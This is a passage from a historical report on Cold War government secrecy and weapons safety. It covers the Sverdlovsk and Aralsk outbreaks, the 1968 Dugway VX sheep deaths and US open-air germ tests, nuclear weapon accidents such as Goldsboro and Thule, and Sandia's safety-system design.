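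The papers are good evidence for why the cover story lasted, but they do not show why officials adopted it in 1979. The Soviet government had also hidden the Kyshtym explosion, which broke no such treaty. In 1979 it could have told a less damaging lie by blaming an accident in vaccine research. Military officials at Compound 19 said in the early 1990s that they had been working on a vaccine, but they still denied any leak.

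The secrecy extended to Soviet leaders. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, believed the KGB and the military had lied to him about the cause. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev what Hoffman calls a very selective history of the program. By Yeltsin's account, the head of the KGB had ordered the Sverdlovsk production facilities scrapped after the outbreak, but the military moved the work elsewhere. The move increased the danger. Wampler and Blanton report that a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

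As Russia's president, Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak, and he approved better pensions for the victims' families. Wampler and Blanton wrote in 2001 that survivors had apparently never received the increase. Within months of Yeltsin's admission, the head of his own disarmament committee doubted that the infection had come from Compound 19. Under Vladimir Putin, the government has maintained that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever had an offensive biological weapons program and that all the research was defensive. According to Scientific American, Russia has not allowed foreign groups into the three military institutes involved. The US State Department has repeatedly said that Russia may be violating the treaty, but it has not published the details outsiders would need to assess that claim.

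### Smallpox at Aralsk

An earlier outbreak, of smallpox in 1971, stayed hidden for longer and became widely known only in 2002. It infected ten people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and killed three. The first patient had been aboard a research ship that sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons.

Soviet health investigators at the time suggested that she had caught the disease ashore during the voyage. In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister, told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox weapon tested on the island had infected her aboard the ship. Some specialists accept his explanation, but others doubt that the virus could have reached her through the air over such a distance. Burgasov's account is hard to assess because he had overseen the response in Sverdlovsk and then presented the meat story to American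 scientists, but in the Aralsk case he was accusing the government he had once served.

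## Dugway: open-air weapons tests and the 1968 sheep deaths

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died on ranches in Utah after a jet sprayed nerve agent over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test range. Like the Soviet authorities after Sverdlovsk, the Army at first denied any part in the deaths. But it investigated, identified the poison within about two months, and admitted this to Congress a year later. By the 1990s it was disputing its responsibility again. The flight was one of hundreds of open-air tests that the American military had run since 1949, some over cities whose residents did not know about the tests.

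### Simulated germ attacks on cities

In 1948 a defense committee warned that the United States was especially vulnerable to covert germ attack, and suggested test releases of harmless organisms in ventilation systems, subways and water supplies. The Army's internal history, *US Army Activity in the U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (1977), traces the city tests to that report. The testers used simulants, bacteria or particles that travel through the air like a weapon but that scientists then considered safe. The first large-area test took place in San Francisco Bay in September 1950, with two kinds of bacteria and a fluorescent powder. In June 1966 testers spread bacteria through three Manhattan subway lines, partly by dropping light bulbs filled with bacteria onto the tracks, according to the broadcaster PBS. They calculated that a real attack at rush hour would give large numbers of people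 an infectious dose.

In other tests, the Army wanted to learn how much of a germ weapon it would need to attack Soviet cities such as Moscow and Leningrad. According to the National Research Council's *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997), the planners doubted that wind tunnels could reproduce a city's weather, and a full-size mock city would have cost too much, so they looked for North American cities that resembled the targets. St. Louis and Minneapolis came closest to bracketing the Soviet winter climate. The planners chose zinc cadmium sulfide as the simulant. The powder is easy to detect because it glows, and its particles are the right size to reach deep into the lungs. The testers needed help from the police and air-pollution officers, and told city officials that they were studying smoke screens to hide cities from aircraft.

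The military had a reason to hide which cities it was preparing to attack, much as the Air Force had a reason to hide the purpose of the Green Run at Hanford. But the secrecy also kept doctors from knowing that anyone had released bacteria. One of the organisms released in San Francisco was *Serratia marcescens*. Balcom reports in *This is (Not) a Test* that eleven patients went to hospital with rare infections within days of the release and that one of them, Edward Nevin, died. His family later sued the government.

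It is still uncertain whether the test infected them. At a May 1977 hearing, printed in the Senate Committee on Human Resources' *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977* (1977), a senator asked whether doctors could have found the source if someone had alerted them in 1950. The head of Maryland's public health laboratories thought it might have been possible, though quite difficult, with better information about the cases. Matthew Meselson said the tests had not increased the country's security "by one iota". None of the four scientists at the hearing knew of a completely safe biological simulant.

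Newsday revealed the tests in December 1976, and the Army gave the Senate its account the following March. Douglas's *Operation Sea-Spray* counts 239 open-air biological tests between 1949 and 1969. The National Research Council, using the Army's 1977 report, counts 160 tests with simulants at 66 places in the United States and Canada, and 34 tests that involved zinc cadmium sulfide. The lower total covers only simulants, which may explain the difference. Both counts may be incomplete, because some of the detailed working papers no longer existed when the Army wrote its history. Even so, a senator who had criticized the Army called its report probably the most comprehensive that any government had published on such work.

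### Live agents at sea

In 1962 the Army opened the Deseret Test Center in Salt Lake City to run trials outside the continental United States. These trials included Project SHAD (Shipboard Hazard and Defense), which tested how well warships could withstand chemical and biological attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president's science advisers and other bodies reviewed the center's plans in secret. The deputy defense secretary approved only part of the first program. In April 1963 President Kennedy required his own approval for any experiment that might have lasting effects on the environment.

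People outside the test center could therefore question its plans despite classification. But many of the servicemen who took part learned only decades later what the testers had released. In 2002 the Defense Department acknowledged for the first time that some of the 1960s tests had used real chemical and biological weapons (Los Angeles Times, 2002). According to Pentagon descriptions printed in the Deseret News, a trial called Shady Grove used the bacteria that cause Q fever and tularemia, and another, near Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific in the autumn of 1968, used a bacterial toxin. *Cold War Bioweapon Tests Included California* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) describes another 27 secret tests, the last in 1973, that exposed troops and perhaps thousands of civilians to various compounds.

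### How VX reached Skull Valley

Dugway lies in the desert southwest of Salt Lake City. Its staff had run 170 spray trials with nerve agents since 1953, according to *Deception & Misdirection*, a skeptical account of the sheep affair from the Capital Research Center, an advocacy group. On 13 March 1968 they fired an artillery shell containing nerve agent, burned about 160 gallons of nerve agent in an open pit, and sent up an F-4 jet to spray the nerve agent VX over a target about 27 miles west of Skull Valley.

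VX is a thick, oily liquid that stops people from breathing by disrupting the nervous system. A drop on the skin can kill within about 15 minutes. VX evaporates slowly and stays toxic for at least several days, so an army can spray it on plants before enemy troops march through. The jet carried 320 gallons of it, according to *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026). The pilot was supposed to release the liquid low over the target, but a valve opened too slowly, and VX kept dribbling out as the jet climbed.

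Droplets released at that height had longer to drift before they landed. Woolf's *Army* (1998), an article in The Salt Lake Tribune, reconstructs the weather from Dugway's records. The wind blew from the northwest during the test and later from the west as a small storm front passed, a shift that would have carried the droplets toward the flocks. A rain shower that evening could then have washed them onto the ground. Sheep were especially vulnerable because they can get their water from snow, so they swallowed the agent with both the snow and the grass.

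The sheep began dying on 14 March. Axios' *Flashback* (2024) puts the toll at about 6,400 dead within a week, plus 600 slaughtered because they could no longer move or eat. The first scientists to arrive suspected poisonous plants. Dugway's incident log records a call at 12:30 a.m. on 17 March, in which a University of Utah scientist told the range's head of ecology that 3,000 sheep were dead.

### Denial, admission and denial

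Dugway's press officer told reporters that the range had done no testing that could have killed the sheep. The denial lasted about a week, until 21 March, when Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document describing the test. On 18 April the Defense Department conceded that the evidence "points to the Army's involvement" but said too many questions remained to assign blame.

The Army's own investigation, under Brigadier General William Stone, produced a report of more than 1,000 pages that year. Its scientists found a chemical related to Dugway's nerve agent in the blood, stomachs and livers of the dead sheep, although experts doubted that there was enough of it to kill them. Stone was firmer when he testified under oath to a House subcommittee in May 1969. He said the Army had "finally and definitely" identified the poison as nerve gas in mid-May 1968, and he described the faulty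 valve. The Army's witnesses also confirmed, after much argument, that the press officer had not told the truth. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1969) reprinted the New York Times report of the session.

Later laboratory work strengthened the case. In 1970 researchers at the Army's Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland reported that snow and grass samples received about three weeks after the deaths contained VX, and called the evidence "incontrovertible". They could not calculate exactly how much the sheep had swallowed, but thought it could have been enough to kill them. In 1972 Edgewood researchers fed sheep grass contaminated with VX and saw the same symptoms as in Skull Valley. Sheep that ate grass treated with common insecticides had different symptoms, which undercut the military's early suggestion that insecticides had caused the deaths.

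Woolf made the 1970 report public on 1 January 1998. A spokesman for the Downwinders, a local group that monitored the military, called it the first documented admission that VX had killed the sheep, but Stone's testimony to Congress had come almost 29 years earlier, in 1969. The commander of Dugway responded that the Army "did not, and still doesn't, accept responsibility" for the deaths. He said only that the test "may have" contributed to them, which was less than Stone had conceded. He added that every government investigation had cleared Dugway's staff of negligence.

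Classification explains only part of the 1970 report's long obscurity. The Army marked the report confidential, sent it to a few military libraries, and declassified it in 1978. It then stayed filed away for 20 years, although no secrecy rule prevented its release. The Army also never produced a full retrospective study, which might have settled the question in public.

The Army's nerve agent, VX, is by far the most likely cause of the sheep deaths, because none of the objections to that explanation accounts for the VX in the snow and grass. The historian Albert Mauroni noted that some surviving sheep breathed normally and bled internally, which is not typical of nerve agent poisoning. Other skeptics have said that no other kind of animal fell ill, but searchers found a few dead birds and rabbits, and the sheep's habit of eating snow helps to explain why so many more of them died.

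### The ranchers and their neighbors

The government compensated the ranchers, but accounts of the amount differ. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate* reports that Alvin Hatch, who owned about 90 percent of the affected sheep, received $376,685. *Like Sheep to the Slaughter?* (Davidson, 1993) gives a total of $1 million for all the ranchers, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.

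The Army insisted that nobody in the valley had been harmed. Davidson interviewed Ray Peck, who was outside on the night of the test and ate a handful of fresh snow the next morning. Peck then noticed dead birds and a dying rabbit. Dugway officials later landed a helicopter in his yard and took blood from his family. The Pecks developed what Army documents describe as possible symptoms of a low dose of VX, and reported headaches, numbness and bouts of paranoia for years afterwards.

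The link to VX is unproven, and Davidson explains why it is likely to stay that way. Scientists now consider the original blood tests inconclusive. Reports on the accident had called for follow-up tests on residents, but the Army followed up only on the livestock. Leaders of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute, whose reservation contains some of the burial pits, suspect that the accident was connected to the deaths of several older people soon afterwards, but they do not expect ever to prove it.

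VX stays toxic for days, so a warning from the Army on 14 March not to eat snow or handle the carcasses could have helped. Instead, the Army's spokesman was denying that there had been any dangerous test.

### What ended the open-air tests

The Army tightened its rules for open-air testing after a committee under the Surgeon General reviewed them in 1968. The Surgeon General told the House subcommittee that almost all of any agent released would now stay on the range. He conceded that a small amount might land outside it, and that a strong wind could conceivably carry some to travelers on a highway 30 miles north.

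The Army had also appointed what it called an independent committee to oversee its safety practices. Henry Reuss, who chaired the subcommittee, noticed that the membership list gave the job of every member except the safety committee's chairman. That chairman worked for DuPont, one of the country's 50 largest defense contractors. The Army's witness said he still considered the committee independent.

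Congress imposed firmer limits that November. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Environmental dangers of open-air testing of lethal chemicals* (1969) appeared on 12 November, and a week later Nixon signed a defense bill that restricted open-air tests of lethal chemical agents and of any biological agent in the United States. The defense secretary had to determine that a test was necessary for national security, submit the details to federal health officials, and notify Congress 30 days in advance. Open-air testing of lethal chemical weapons in the United States ended, although the law did not ban it outright.

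On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether, but he kept the country's chemical weapons, including VX, and promised only not to use lethal ones first. The sheep deaths are often listed among his reasons, though they were probably not the main one. If they had been, he would more likely have given up nerve agents than germs.

The Army's history instead traces the decision to criticism of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and to negotiations at the United Nations, where Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately. It also reports that commanders could not rely on germs because they could not control where the disease would spread. The history does not mention the sheep, although a work about biological weapons had little reason to. A 1969 speech in the Congressional Record also attributes the first complaints to Vietnam, and calls the sheep deaths the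 first major incident at home. The accident probably contributed a lot to the restrictions on testing and less to the renunciation.

### What the health reviews could not settle

The National Research Council's 1997 review concluded that the zinc cadmium sulfide releases had exposed residents to too little of the powder to make them ill. Few studies of the compound itself were available, so the review drew on research into other, more toxic forms of cadmium.

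The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, compared veterans of Project SHAD's ship trials with similar veterans who had not taken part. In 2007 it reported that the two groups had about the same overall death rate. More of the SHAD veterans had died of heart disease, but the researchers had no data on smoking and other common risks, so they could not tell whether the tests were responsible. A second study, in 2016, found no evidence that SHAD veterans as a whole were in worse health.

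Nobody recorded how much of each agent individual sailors had breathed, so these studies, like the Hanford thyroid study, could have missed a small effect. Records of much of the military's other Cold War research are also incomplete. GAO's *Human Experimentation* (1994) identified hundreds of experiments on hundreds of thousands of people, and warned that the exact numbers may never be known.

### Live anthrax in the mail

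Dugway went on working with dangerous germs to develop defenses against them. It grew anthrax spores, irradiated them with gamma rays to kill them, and shipped them to government, university and commercial laboratories, which used them to develop tests and detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. Officials then discovered that Dugway had been sending out live spores for more than ten years. The shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories, including those that received material secondhand. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

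A Pentagon review in July 2015 found that scientists did not know enough about how much radiation it takes to kill a large batch of spores. Dugway's staff also tested only a small part of each batch for survivors, so they could easily miss a few live spores. An Army investigation under Major General Paul Ostrowski found that Dugway's leaders had been complacent and had not responded properly to earlier mistakes, but it did not hold any one person directly responsible for the shipments.

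Secrecy had little to do with this failure. Many recipients worked outside the military and were free to test the samples, but for years they trusted the certificates that came with them.

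## US nuclear weapon accidents and who was told about them

The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with its nuclear weapons, all between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. The military's internal records list far more events than the public count. Secrecy kept the public and some allied governments from learning what had happened. Important facts also failed to reach weapon designers and even a president, though all of them had the necessary clearances.

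### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand

"Broken Arrow" is the military's code name for a serious nuclear weapon accident. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the Pentagon's list of accidents and its definition of an accident. The definition covers an unauthorized launch that could start a war, a nuclear detonation, the burning or non-nuclear explosion of a weapon, radioactive contamination, the loss or theft of a weapon, and a hazard to the public. Lesser events have other code names, such as "Bent Spear" and "Dull Sword".

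According to *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014), the Pentagon published a list of 17 accidents in 1968 and had raised the number to 27 by 1977. A missile explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 prompted the current list, according to *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (Unredacted, 2013). That winter, government researchers searched the available records and applied the current definition to old events. They dropped two accidents from the 1968 list, including one in which a warhead fell eight feet aboard a ship and was only dented. They believed the new list was complete but conceded that an early accident might be missing, because the services had followed different reporting rules. Maggelet and Oskins note that the list omits four accidents during Thor missile launches at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the Pentagon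 had told the press about at least two of them.

A much longer list circulated inside the military. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967) was a secret compilation for commanders and others responsible for the weapons, and it covered July 1957 to March 1967. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act. In Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, he says it has about 1,000 entries.

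Much of the difference comes from definitions. The internal tally includes inert training bombs, a damaged case of detonators, and boxes of explosive that a forklift pushed off a trailer. More alarmingly, it also includes a live bomb that fell through the closed doors of an aircraft waiting to take off. Another live bomb dropped out during unloading because a crewman, after a 22-hour mission, hit the bomb release instead of the door lever. Neither bomb burned, exploded or went missing, and neither event is on the public list. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons had been in incidents between 1950 and 1968, but that figure counts weapons, and one accident can involve several.

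Definitions do not explain every omission from the official list of accidents. In January 1961, a fighter at Lakenheath, an American base in England, dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engine. The fuel caught fire and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the plane, but firefighters put them out before the bomb's conventional explosive went off. According to Schlosser, the American and British governments both denied that this happened. The official list omits it but includes a very similar fire at a Pacific base in 1959, although that bomb's nuclear material was not near the aircraft.

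Schlosser also argues that 16 of the 32 listed accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion. A nuclear bomb uses conventional explosive to compress a core of plutonium or enriched uranium. In many early weapons, the core was a separate capsule that crews inserted only when preparing to use the bomb. From the late 1950s, new "sealed-pit" weapons had the core permanently inside, which made them quicker to use but more dangerous in a crash. The list also omits at least one accident that might have posed a nuclear risk.

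### How close the Goldsboro bomb came

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Three of the eight crew died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons (four million tons of TNT), fell from the plane.

To drop such a bomb deliberately, the crew first pulled a safety pin using a cord that ran to the cockpit. As the bomb left the plane, a generator began supplying power. Pressure switches, a parachute, a timer and batteries then operated in turn, and a switch in the nose sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. The crew also had to turn a separate ready/safe switch with a 28-volt signal from the cockpit.

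At Goldsboro, the twisting aircraft pulled the pin from one bomb. Its arming sequence then ran as designed, and the bomb sent its firing signal when it landed. The ready/safe switch, still in the safe position, prevented a nuclear explosion, according to a formerly secret 1987 review quoted in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013). The other bomb's parachute never opened, so its timer did not start the high-voltage battery. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the impact turned this bomb's switch indicator to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts the bomb needed to fire.

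According to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, newspapers reported that the plane had carried nuclear weapons, but the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In January 1963, however, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a government meeting that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented an explosion. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, wrote a secret memo about a popular account of the accident. He corrected several errors in the account but agreed that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The memo became public in September 2013, after Schlosser requested it.

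Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 Steps Away from Detonation*, answers that the bombs were not close to exploding. He counts 19 steps a crew had to perform to arm and drop one, and names two more safety switches that he believes would have blocked the current. He is right that the second bomb was never close. But the 19 steps are what a crew does deliberately, and the crash bypassed several of them. Two Sandia reports written within weeks of the accident, which National Security Archive (2022) published in fuller form, also attribute the first bomb's failure to explode to the ready/safe switch. The laboratory's own specialists therefore reached the same conclusion in 1961, 1969 and 1987.

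The switch was not especially reliable. In a film made for Sandia's own staff, its engineers mention about 30 incidents in which switches of this kind operated by accident. Maggelet replies that in those cases the switch moved but the firing circuit never charged. But at Goldsboro the rest of the sequence had already run, so an accidental turn of the switch could have been enough. The odds of an explosion cannot be estimated from the 30 failures alone, because nobody has published how often such switches did not operate under similar stress.

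Secrecy kept Americans from judging for themselves, for 52 years, how risky it was to fly armed bombers over their towns. But it is hard to show that secrecy caused the accident or delayed a repair. General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command, had complained about the cords in 1959, and a program to remove them was under way when the plane crashed.

### Thule, Palomares and the allies

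The B-52 that crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland on 21 January 1968 was part of a safety arrangement for the base's radar station, which scanned for Soviet missiles. The Strategic Air Command kept a bomber overhead at all hours so that, if commanders lost contact with the station, the crew could tell them whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable.

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes an occasion when headquarters lost contact with its warning stations and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. A B-52 near Thule radioed that there had been no attack. The telephone and telegraph lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado.

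In 1968 a fire forced the crew to abandon the bomber, and one of the seven men died. The plane hit the sea ice about seven miles from the runway, and the conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. Sagan uses the accident to argue that a backup can create a new danger. If the bomber had hit the radar station, it could have knocked out the station and produced the same sign of attack that the bomber was there to check. But an unarmed plane could have kept the same watch, so much of the danger came from giving the job to a bomber on nuclear alert. Within days, McNamara ordered the weapons off such flights.

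Denmark, which governs Greenland, banned nuclear weapons from its territory. But in 1957 Prime Minister H. C. Hansen secretly allowed the United States to store them at Thule, according to Sri Lanka Guardian's *Greenland's Nuclear Secret* (2025), which reports on newly published documents. Armed bombers later flew over Greenland almost continuously, according to Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate*. The Danish public did not know the extent of this, partly because its leaders had hidden it. After the crash, the two governments negotiated for four months before reaching a new agreement, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Denmark did not commission a full historical inquiry until 1995.

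Once the Danes knew about the accident, they could influence the cleanup. American officials wanted to leave the wreckage in place, but Danish scientists insisted on its removal. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's* (2026) reports that the Americans gave way because the future of the base was probably at stake. Crews shipped 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris to the United States. They never found a uranium part from one of the bombs. When the State Department released its history of the accident, it withheld a remark an American official had made to a Danish diplomat a few days after the crash.

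Two years earlier, another B-52 had collided with a tanker over Palomares, a village in southern Spain, killing seven airmen. Conventional explosive in two of its bombs went off and spread plutonium over the fields, and a third bomb landed in the sea. The Spanish government asked the Americans not to mention the nuclear side of the accident. Air Force press officers told reporters that they had not yet found "the thing that is not a bomb". By 1969 the United States had paid villagers about $600,000 in compensation.

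The Air Force tested the American servicemen who cleaned up Palomares for plutonium in their urine, but discounted many of the high readings on the grounds that dust had contaminated the samples. Veterans who later fell ill had to rely on those records when they sought benefits. In 2022 Congress passed the PACT Act, which lets veterans who took part in the Palomares or Thule cleanups claim benefits for certain cancers without proving that radiation caused them.

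### A hydrogen bomb near Okinawa

On 5 December 1965, an A-4 attack jet carrying a one-megaton hydrogen bomb rolled off an elevator on the aircraft carrier USS *Ticonderoga* and sank with its pilot in about 16,000 feet of water. William Lane, a bomb handler who saw the accident, thought that the crew had not prepared properly for a loading drill and that the pilot could not reach the controls to stop the plane. He recalled that someone unofficially asked the crew to forget the incident (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989)).

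The Japanese government first learned of the 1965 loss of a US hydrogen bomb from the Pentagon's 1981 list, which placed it "more than 500 miles from land". In May 1989 the Pentagon admitted that the bomb lay about 80 miles from Japan's Ryukyu Islands. The Washington Post's *U.S. Confirms '65 Loss of H-Bomb Near Japanese Islands* (1989) attributes the discovery to William Arkin, a naval specialist, and Greenpeace, who had obtained Navy documents. According to Deseret News' *U.S. Admits Losing H-Bomb Near Japan in '65*, a Japanese official said his government had understood the distance as 500 miles from the Asian mainland. That reading might explain the figure, but "land" would also include the islands.

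The true position would not have helped anyone build a bomb, but it was awkward for the Navy because the carrier was sailing from the Vietnam War to a port in Japan, which did not allow nuclear weapons within its borders. The Pentagon had said in 1981 that "diplomatic considerations" kept it from giving the locations of most overseas accidents.

The health risk was probably small. The Los Angeles Times article *Lost H-Bomb Leaked Radioactivity but Is Harmless, U.S. Tells Japan* reports that the Defense Department told Japan in 1989 that water pressure had broken the bomb open and that its nuclear material had leaked and settled on the seabed, with no effect on the environment. Japan, which for 24 years had lacked the information it needed to ask about the bomb, accepted this account but appointed experts to review it.

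### The warhead at Damascus

In September 1980 an Air Force repairman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell down the silo, bounced and pierced a fuel tank. About eight and a half hours later the leaking fuel exploded, killing one member of the response team and injuring 21 other Air Force personnel. The blast threw the nine-megaton warhead about 600 feet. Searchers recovered it intact, and it had released no radioactive material.

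Pentagon policy was to neither confirm nor deny that a nuclear weapon was at any particular place. It allowed exceptions after an accident, depending on "the possibility of public hazard or alarm". But the Air Force would not confirm to local officials that the missile had a warhead, although they had to decide whom to evacuate and whether to prepare for plutonium as well as toxic fuel. The secret had little military value, since the Soviet Union could safely assume that an intercontinental missile on alert was armed.

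No one seems to have been injured because of the silence about the warhead, since the fuel caused the damage and the warhead stayed intact. Local officials would have been badly prepared if it had not. Fuel leaks were a familiar hazard to the Air Force, which had acknowledged 125 accidents at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979 by the time the Center for Defense Information wrote about Damascus.

### What people with clearances did not know

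Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, Sandia's leading safety engineers, had never seen the military's internal accident tally until Schlosser showed it to them, and many of the accidents were new to them. Classification explains why the Air Force would not talk to an Arkansas sheriff, but these two men held the necessary clearances. A 1959 Sandia study had already identified the problem. Its author struggled to get accident data from the armed services and recommended a regular channel for sharing it. The National Security Archive could not establish whether anyone had created one.

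Pride and career concerns also made some officials unwilling to hear about safety problems, even though everyone involved was allowed to know the facts. When Sandia's engineers proposed devices to guard against handling errors, which they called "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In the 1970s, senior defense officials reacted angrily to a Sandia briefing that displayed burned and crushed weapon parts, because they took it as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

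Reassuring summaries could mislead even a president. In 1958 Dwight Eisenhower and his top military adviser gave the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, an optimistic account of weapon safety, unaware that sealed-pit weapons were about to enter service. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, soon warned that a crash involving a sealed-pit weapon could scatter plutonium, as later happened at Palomares and Thule. That August a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

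Responders also sometimes lacked expertise that others in the program had. In December 1964, a warhead fell 75 feet inside a missile silo in South Dakota. The Air Force had asked the weapons laboratories for help but was ready to move the warhead without them. A laboratory official persuaded the Air Force to wait, and engineers then took precautions against a static spark. Their report recommended that the laboratories respond to future accidents "whether requested or not".

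Classification sometimes directly blocked the sharing of safety lessons. After he retired, Stevens wrote a history of weapon safety and tried to keep it at the lowest level of restriction so that many specialists could read it. Sandia gave it a higher classification, and DOE also raised the classification of a shorter version he prepared. But Stevens had himself favored some secrecy. In 1961 he worried that training manuals could show a rogue insider how to set off a weapon, so he recommended removing unnecessary detail and giving the manuals to fewer people.

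### Why the absence of a nuclear explosion proves little

The best argument for the system is that no American nuclear weapon has ever accidentally exploded with even a partial nuclear yield. Schlosser himself attributes much of this record to the designers' skill, military discipline and luck. The bombs were in fires, falls and midair collisions, and in several accidents their safety devices worked as intended.

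But if Schlosser is right about the official list, at most 16 of its accidents could have produced a nuclear explosion. If each had the same chance *p* of doing so, the chance that none would is (1 − *p*)^16. When *p* is 4 percent, the chance of no explosion is 52 percent, which is more likely than not. It falls to 5 percent only when *p* reaches about 17 percent. The thousand entries in the internal tally add less evidence than their number suggests, since many involved training weapons or minor damage.

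After the crashes of the 1960s, safety officials set a much stricter standard, an annual risk of no more than one in a million for the whole arsenal. Experience alone could not show that the weapons met it. Even with a risk of 2 percent a year, 20,000 times the limit, the country would have had a slightly better than even chance of getting through the 31 years on the list without a nuclear explosion.

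An engineer can learn more by studying how each safety device behaved, but the devices may not fail independently. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk negligible, partly because a sealed-pit weapon had four separate controls. If each control failed independently in one accident out of 100, all four would fail together in only one out of 100 million. At Goldsboro, however, the bomber's breakup set off several arming steps at once, so multiplying the odds this way would have made the bomb look far safer than it was.

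In the mid-1970s Sandia's specialists reviewed the stockpile and found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or a crash. Senior officials decided that, since no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred, they could order more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The specialists found this disturbing and began listing the weapons they thought the military should retire or modify.

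## How engineers inside the classified complex made nuclear weapons safer

Besides listing dangerous weapons, Sandia's specialists developed a new safety system between 1968 and 1972. They worked entirely inside the classified complex, and the system became the basis for later American designs. It is the best evidence in the weapons record that a secret program can correct its own mistakes. Adding the system to weapons already in service took much longer. The weapon that caused the most concern stayed on alert bombers until 1990, and by then Congress and the press had taken up the matter.

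### Always and never

A nuclear weapon should always explode when the president orders it and never at any other time. Designers find it hard to meet both demands because a switch that blocks an accidental signal might also jam and block a deliberate one. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements" but did not specify how much readiness the military should give up for safety.

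Before 1968 the military typically required the chance of accidental detonation to be below one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. This worried Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the AEC, because if the limit applied to each weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would carry a risk of about one in 100 (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*).

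In March 1968 Walske set two targets. For a weapon in normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion was to be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime. For a weapon in a fire, crash or other accident, the limit was one in a million per accident. With 10,000 weapons, the first target allows a total risk of one in 100,000 over their lifetimes, or one in two million per year if they serve for 20 years.

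Another requirement concerned the conventional explosive, which must squeeze the plutonium evenly to produce a full nuclear explosion. A bullet or a fire is more likely to set it off at one spot. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists under Sidney Drell, reprints the rule. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation starting at any single point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. The nuclear design itself must ensure this without relying on a safety device. A one-point-safe bomb can still scatter plutonium, as happened at Thule.

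### What fire did to the circuits

Earlier engineers relied on guesses about how a damaged weapon would behave. They assumed that a short circuit to ground would disable it and that soldered joints would melt and cut the current. According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), some of these assumptions had no technical basis and were "grossly misleading".

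From 1969 to 1972, Sandia heated and burned the materials used in weapon electronics. The charred plastic insulation conducted electricity, so current could flow between circuits designed to be separate. A fire could therefore supply the 28 volts needed to operate a safety switch like the one at Goldsboro.

Sandia's staff also tried to calculate every way a weapon's circuits could fail. To let a contractor help without going through classification procedures, they drew up an imaginary electric stove with switches like those in early weapons. Even the stove could fail in far too many ways for them to examine. Stevens, who ran the safety department, concluded that they should instead design a few parts whose behavior in an accident they could predict. He wanted to put those parts on a table, state how they would behave, and invite skeptics to prove him wrong. His staff had the basic design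 by mid-1969.

### How the safety system works

The design starts with a barrier that keeps stray electricity and other energy away from the parts needed to set off the weapon. The space inside the barrier is called the exclusion region. A barrier with no opening would make the weapon safe but useless, so the barrier needs an opening that only a deliberate act can unlock.

Rugged mechanical devices called strong links guard the opening. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the firing system to a vault in which each strong link opens a door. A weapon normally has two strong links. One responds to a code that the crew sends, and the other responds to evidence that the weapon is in flight, such as a missile's acceleration or a shell's spin.

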